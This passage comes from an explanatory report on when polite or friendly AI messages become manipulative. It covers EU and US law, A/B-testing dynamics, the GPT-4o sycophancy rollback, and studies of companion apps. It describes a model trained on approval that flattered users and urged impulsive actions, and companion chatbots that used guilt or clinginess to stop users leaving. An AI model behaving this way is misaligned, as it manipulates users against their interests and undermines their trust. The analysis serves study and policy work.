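The reply shows that a tone isn't manipulative just because it influences people. But the reply doesn't make every tone acceptable, because the bank can be civil without claiming to miss Sam or inventing a deadline. Having to choose some tone is also different from searching for the one that gets the most compliance. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of a reminder and keeps the one that brings in the most documents. If it works because customers wrongly think they are about to lose their accounts, the company has adopted a deceptive message even though no one planned to deceive.

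### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The main European rule on this subject doesn't require anyone to have planned the deception. It is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold:

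1. A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads people to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
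4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

The word "purposefully" is misleading because, according to the guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings, even if nobody intended it to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the same interpretation. A model that learned to flatter users could therefore meet the second condition even if nobody designed it to flatter. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions. *Red Lines* also notes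 that the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones.

Ordinary politeness does not come close to meeting the other conditions. The guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion, and they describe an informed decision as one based on understanding the options, risks and benefits. A large effect alone would not be enough. Cox and colleagues found polite corrections much more persuasive than orders, but a suggestion to eat a lighter meal leaves people just as able to weigh their options as an order does.

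A polite message would break this rule only if it hid or distorted something important and was likely to cause serious harm. An investment chatbot might break it by building a lonely user's affection over several months, then writing that it would be hurt if the user didn't move their savings into a risky fund. "I miss you" from a language app would almost certainly not meet the harm condition, and a timer that sends a fixed sentence is probably not an AI system.

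Mistakes in friendly messages usually fall outside the ban too. The guidelines suggest that occasional errors, such as the bank chatbot's false claim about phone bills, may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has explained the system's limits and added safeguards. Providers have less leeway in sensitive areas such as health and elections.

### Dark patterns in consumer law

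EU consumer law is easier to break because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make a transaction they otherwise wouldn't. According to the European Commission, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to have this effect on an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed and careful.

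Such a person probably won't mistake "I miss you" for real longing. But even a true statement can mislead if its presentation distorts the reader's decision. If a bank writes "Almost there!" when Sam still has four documents to find, the problem is the false impression of progress rather than the exclamation mark.

The EU's Digital Services Act also bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms and only where the directive and data protection law don't already apply. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a broader law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The European Parliament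 and the Council of the EU had not yet taken positions when the Commission published the proposal, and the law would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

Two details of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act could bring a wider range of friendly messages under consumer law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. A message that draws someone back to an app could therefore be unfair even if the person buys nothing. The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Sending "I miss you" to someone the company knows has just lost a partner would be harder to defend than sending it to everybody.

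The proposal includes a list of designs that would always be illegal. A leaked draft listed ten, including fake notifications, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). That presumably covers an alert that falsely announces a message from a friend. A notification in which an app openly claims to miss its user is less clearly fake. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the law would also ban false claims that a product has almost sold out. Fines could reach 6% of a company's global turnover.

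These rules protect consumers, and a driver who signs up with a ride-sharing company to earn money may not count as one. The AI Act protects people whether or not they are consumers, but its harm condition is much harder to meet. A cheerful message that leads a driver into slightly unprofitable work could therefore fall outside both laws.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. 404 Media reports that the agency has condemned subscriptions that are difficult to cancel, pre-ticked boxes and terms hidden in small print. Friendly wording could contribute to deception if it misled a reasonable customer about something that mattered to their choice. An example would be a warm "No commitment!" on a contract that renews automatically.

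### Children and companion chatbots

The KIDS Act, an EU law for children that the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes closest to targeting friendliness itself. As Roeingh (2026) describes it in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover general-purpose chatbots, so it could apply to a homework helper that tells a child how much it enjoys their company. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

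A chatbot that thanks a child or gently corrects a wrong answer would be safe under this rule, because neither imitates a close relationship. One that writes "I was lonely without you" every afternoon might not be, even if the child never spends money and suffers no serious harm. For cases in between, Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may appear only over time. A bank can check whether a deadline is real before it sends Sam a reminder, but the maker of a companion chatbot would have to judge whether a friendly phrase, repeated for months, is likely to make a child dependent on the chatbot.

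## How large is the risk, and what would reduce it?

A friendly message can be legal and still do harm if it shifts a few decisions among millions of people. The harm can grow if a company keeps whichever wording gets the most responses, or if a chatbot uses affection to stop people from leaving. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others, and there is less of it on ordinary courtesy than on flattery and emotional pressure.

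### A small effect on a million messages

In the driver study by Wang and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in politeness was associated with a 0.1 percentage point increase in first trips. If politeness caused the differences the study found, which it can't establish, making a million messages more polite by that amount would lead to 1,000 more first trips and 38,000 more replies.

Even if the link is causal, the number of people affected is probably lower than 1,000. The researchers counted a first trip as a success for every message the driver had received in the previous seven days. If drivers typically got four messages that week, 1,000 extra successes would mean about 250 extra drivers.

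Whether those extra trips are a harm depends on who makes them and what they give up:

total harm = messages × change in the outcome × share of the extra people who lose × average loss

Suppose 50 of the 250 drivers give up work that pays $15 an hour for driving that pays $11 after costs, while the other 200 give up work that pays $9. After 100 hours each, the first group has lost $20,000 and the second has gained $40,000, so drivers as a whole are $20,000 better off. The company, which takes $6 for each hour of driving, has made $150,000.

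The same tiny effect can be serious when a decision has higher stakes. If a friendly message led 0.1% of a million people to move their savings into an unsuitable fund, and each lost $2,000, they would lose $2 million in total.

Outsiders would struggle to detect an effect this small. If 5% of people act after a plain message and 5.1% after a friendly one, a randomised test needs about 750,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company can run that test on its own customers, but a university or consumer group would need the company's help.

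### How testing can select for pressure

A company that improves its messages by trial and error usually repeats the same steps:

1. Writers or a language model produce several versions of a message.
2. Software sends each version to randomly chosen users and counts one outcome, such as how many return to an app within a day.
3. The company keeps the version with the highest count.
4. It produces new variations on the winner and tests again.

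Nobody in this process has to want to manipulate users. The table shows an invented series of tests at a language app that writes to people who have stopped practising:

| Round | Winning message | Users who return | Users who return and are later glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your next lesson is ready." | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | "Your next lesson is ready, Sam!" | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 3 | "We miss you, Sam!" | 4.9% | 3.1% |
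| 4 | "Have you given up on us, Sam?" | 5.6% | 2.8% |

The app's staff see only the number of returns, which rises every time. They don't see that the last two messages bring back more people who regret returning and fewer who are glad they did.

Testing can also favour messages that did well by chance. If twenty messages all bring back 4% of users and the company sends each to 5,000 people, the best will typically appear to bring back about 4.5%. Since most trials of tone have found small effects or none, many winning tones are probably no better than the ones they replaced. Repeated testing is more dangerous when the versions also differ in content, because a false deadline is likely to change behaviour more than adding "please".

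### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' approval. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the problem, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

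The sycophancy probably came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses and the developer scores them using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

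A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a furious email they are about to send, and the model could give either of these answers:

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd wait until tomorrow before sending this." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| "Powerful and honest. Send it!" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

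The cautious answer scores higher when approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though no one has changed either signal or decided that the model should flatter. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. But the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

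The A/B test could not correct the training because it had much the same weakness. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well. This fits the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side. OpenAI admitted in its first post, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

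OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part", but published no estimate of how much the approval signal contributed or how many people were harmed. Fortune (2025) reports another possible cause. A hacker compared what appeared to be the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to wording that might have encouraged flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten those instructions as a stopgap, so the two versions would have differed even if the original wording hadn't caused the problem.

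The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can accidentally produce harmful friendliness, and that it can reach millions of people within days. It is weaker evidence about politeness, because the update changed both how the model addressed people and what it encouraged them to do.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Researchers have studied emotional pressure most directly in companion chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply.

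Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. The average counts every app equally, regardless of how many users it has. No human user was trying to leave in the 1,200 goodbyes, so only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes themselves as real.

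The audit can't show why the apps replied this way. A company might have asked for clingy replies, or a model might have learned them in training. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some characters may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The results were:

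| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

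All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The paper describes the largest increase as up to 14 times. In absolute terms, people sent 3.4 more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

People kept talking out of curiosity after the "one more thing" hook and out of anger after the more forceful replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed, although several of the replies seemed designed to cause guilt. Politeness also kept people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the users repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

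The forceful replies, which used neediness or physical restraint, also made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The curiosity hook kept people longest and caused no detectable increase in any of these. A company that monitored complaints would therefore be likely to drop the forceful replies and keep the curiosity hook.

That comparison may make the hook look better than it is, because the researchers replaced the friendly goodbye in the backlash experiment with "Okay. That's all for now", which some readers may have found cold. Participants were also reacting to an imaginary app, and someone who says they would quit might not do so.

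The experiment with Jessie may overstate the effect on real users, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, whereas real users may have their own reasons to leave. It may also understate the effect, because a plea from a new companion after 15 minutes may be much easier to ignore than one from a companion someone has talked to for a year. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but this is weak evidence about relationships that last for months.

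In two sets of conversations with recent AI companions, about 12% included a goodbye. If goodbyes are about as common on the five apps, and the apps treat real users as they treated the simulated ones, about 4% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye (0.12 × 0.374). The risk is probably higher for the most attached users, because goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest.

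### How much of this applies to ordinary politeness?

The experiment with Jessie gives one reason to think that ordinary politeness is fairly harmless. Jessie's ordinary goodbye warmly wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and most then left. The experiment had no curt goodbye for comparison, so it can't show whether warmth delayed anyone. But the warm goodbye delayed people much less than a hint that the chatbot had something left to say.

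But politeness can make pressure harder to notice. Readers rated the polite message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't think less of the app for it. A bank could use the same device by writing "There's something you should know about your account, Sam" and revealing the details only after Sam logs in. Making that message less polite or upbeat would not fix it, because it would still withhold the details.

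Research on political persuasion gives a rough sense of how strong subtle influence can be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

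| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot barely change people's views, a change of tone without any argument seems unlikely to change them more. However, the hidden arguments may have had little effect partly because people seldom raised the subject, which gave the chatbot few chances to argue, whereas tone is present in every message.

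This measure fits some risks better than others. People may defend a political opinion but have no firm view on whether to answer an email tonight. The covert chatbot also argued against people's existing views, whereas a sycophantic one encourages them. The experiment therefore gives little reassurance about cases like the GPT-4o update, where the model urged users to do things they were already tempted to do.

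Other persuasion research also suggests that content matters more than a pleasant manner. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, and traced the advantage to how much information the systems could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. If the advantage had come from a pleasant manner, those limits should not have removed it.

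A single message is also likely to persuade less than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading one message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. The single messages still had an effect, which works out to about seven points on a 100-point scale, but they contained political arguments, unlike a courteous reminder.

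Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about dramatic manipulation, but nobody would notice a shift of a tenth of a point by watching events.

The risk of manipulation is low when a polite message reminds someone about a task they want to finish. It is higher when a system that learns from clicks or approval writes the message, and highest when someone emotionally attached to a chatbot is trying to leave or is making an important decision.

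### Measuring what users wanted

The most direct safeguard against harmful optimisation is to change what the company measures. In the driver study, favourable words were associated with fewer replies but slightly more first trips. A company that treated those associations as causal would remove favourable words to maximise replies and add them to maximise trips.

First trips are a better measure than replies, but they still measure what the company wants. Drivers want to earn money, so the company could compare their earnings after costs, or ask a random sample of them after three months whether they would sign up again. A bank could count customers who still use the account they opened. These measures take longer to collect than clicks or ratings.

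A company can also keep a random group of users on plain, civil wording and out of all the tests. An ordinary A/B test compares each new message with the last winner, so it can miss a large change that builds up in small steps. In the language app's tests, comparison with a group that kept getting "Your next lesson is ready." would have shown that the fourth winner brought back more users but left fewer of them glad.

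A comparison with a plain-wording group can miss small effects. Suppose a bank sends a million reminders, keeps 5% of them plain, and finds that about 20% of customers upload the document. The comparison could reliably detect a difference of about half a percentage point, but not a tenth of a point. It also has to measure the right outcome. If OpenAI had compared only how much people liked the answers, a plain-wording group would not have revealed the sycophancy.

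### Looking for pressure directly

Auditors can search messages for pressure without waiting for harm to show up in the results. The farewell study shows this is practical. Simulated users produced 1,200 conversations, and the two people who classified the replies agreed almost perfectly. A regulator could repeat the check after every major update.

An app may pressure users even if such an audit finds nothing. If 200 replies contain no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Audits can also miss tactics they don't test for. Testing how a chatbot responds to goodbyes would not reveal whether it starts arguments or discourages users from seeing friends, and four exchanges are too few to reveal tactics that depend on what the chatbot remembers about someone.

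After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These changes address the specific failures OpenAI described, but its account includes no results showing how well they work.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a restriction on content in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the model was told to argue for the theory and allowed to lie, it substantially increased belief. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

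People whose model promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more collaborative, and trusted AI more, than people whose model argued against it, so user satisfaction was again a poor warning sign. Requiring accuracy would stop a bank's chatbot from inventing a deadline, but not a companion chatbot from writing "You're leaving already?", which contains no false claim.

### Letting users choose, and telling them

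Letting people set the tone would help those who find cheerfulness irritating. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let users choose among several default personalities, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. A bank might similarly offer a "short and plain" setting for its reminders.

Letting users choose a chatbot's tone protects them only if the choice doesn't change the substance of its answers. Someone who picks a warm chatbot has asked for kind wording, not for agreement with everything they believe. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training a model for warmth can also change what it answers, so a developer would need to check that its answers are equally accurate in every setting. Some people would also knowingly choose flattery, and a setting can't protect them from its effects.

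Disclosure could mean telling people that software wrote a message, or that a company chose the wording because it gets more replies. In the covert persuasion study, the open conversation had by far the larger effect, which suggests that openness doesn't eliminate influence. But the open conversation was also much more concentrated, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. Disclosure may still be worthwhile because it lets people decide whether to listen.

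Teaching people about AI may help them resist manipulation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention gave some protection. It is unclear whether this would extend to friendly wording, because people can recognise a political argument more easily than they can tell why they answered a cheerful email. In the backlash experiment, people who saw a farewell as manipulative tended to be more willing to quit the app, so teaching people to recognise subtle manipulation might also make it less profitable.

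### What developers' guidelines promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the document had "an entire section" on the subject. But OpenAI did not enforce the rule with a test that could block the release.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The guidance now rests on five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that invents reasons to delay a user's goodbye would fit badly with that aim.

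OpenAI's new text also warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In an example similar to the furious email above, the model may point out that the user could regret sending the message, but must leave the decision to the user. This rules out both flattering people and quietly overruling them for their own good.

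OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules on style when it revised its Model Spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. That gives users more control, but it also makes the rules on honesty and agency more important, because a user's taste for praise could otherwise shape the answer.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models. An auditor can check a specific rule, such as one against delaying a goodbye, more easily than a general disposition to care about users, but a disposition might apply to manipulative tactics that no rule mentions.

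Either approach depends on whether models follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published guidelines, found significant gaps and cites the GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI has since built its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe as a way to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. According to KIberblick, OpenAI still cautions that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

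These guidelines also cover only the developers' own models. If Sam's bank chooses a fixed template because it gets the most clicks, neither document applies, and the bank has to check for itself why that template gets more clicks than the others.
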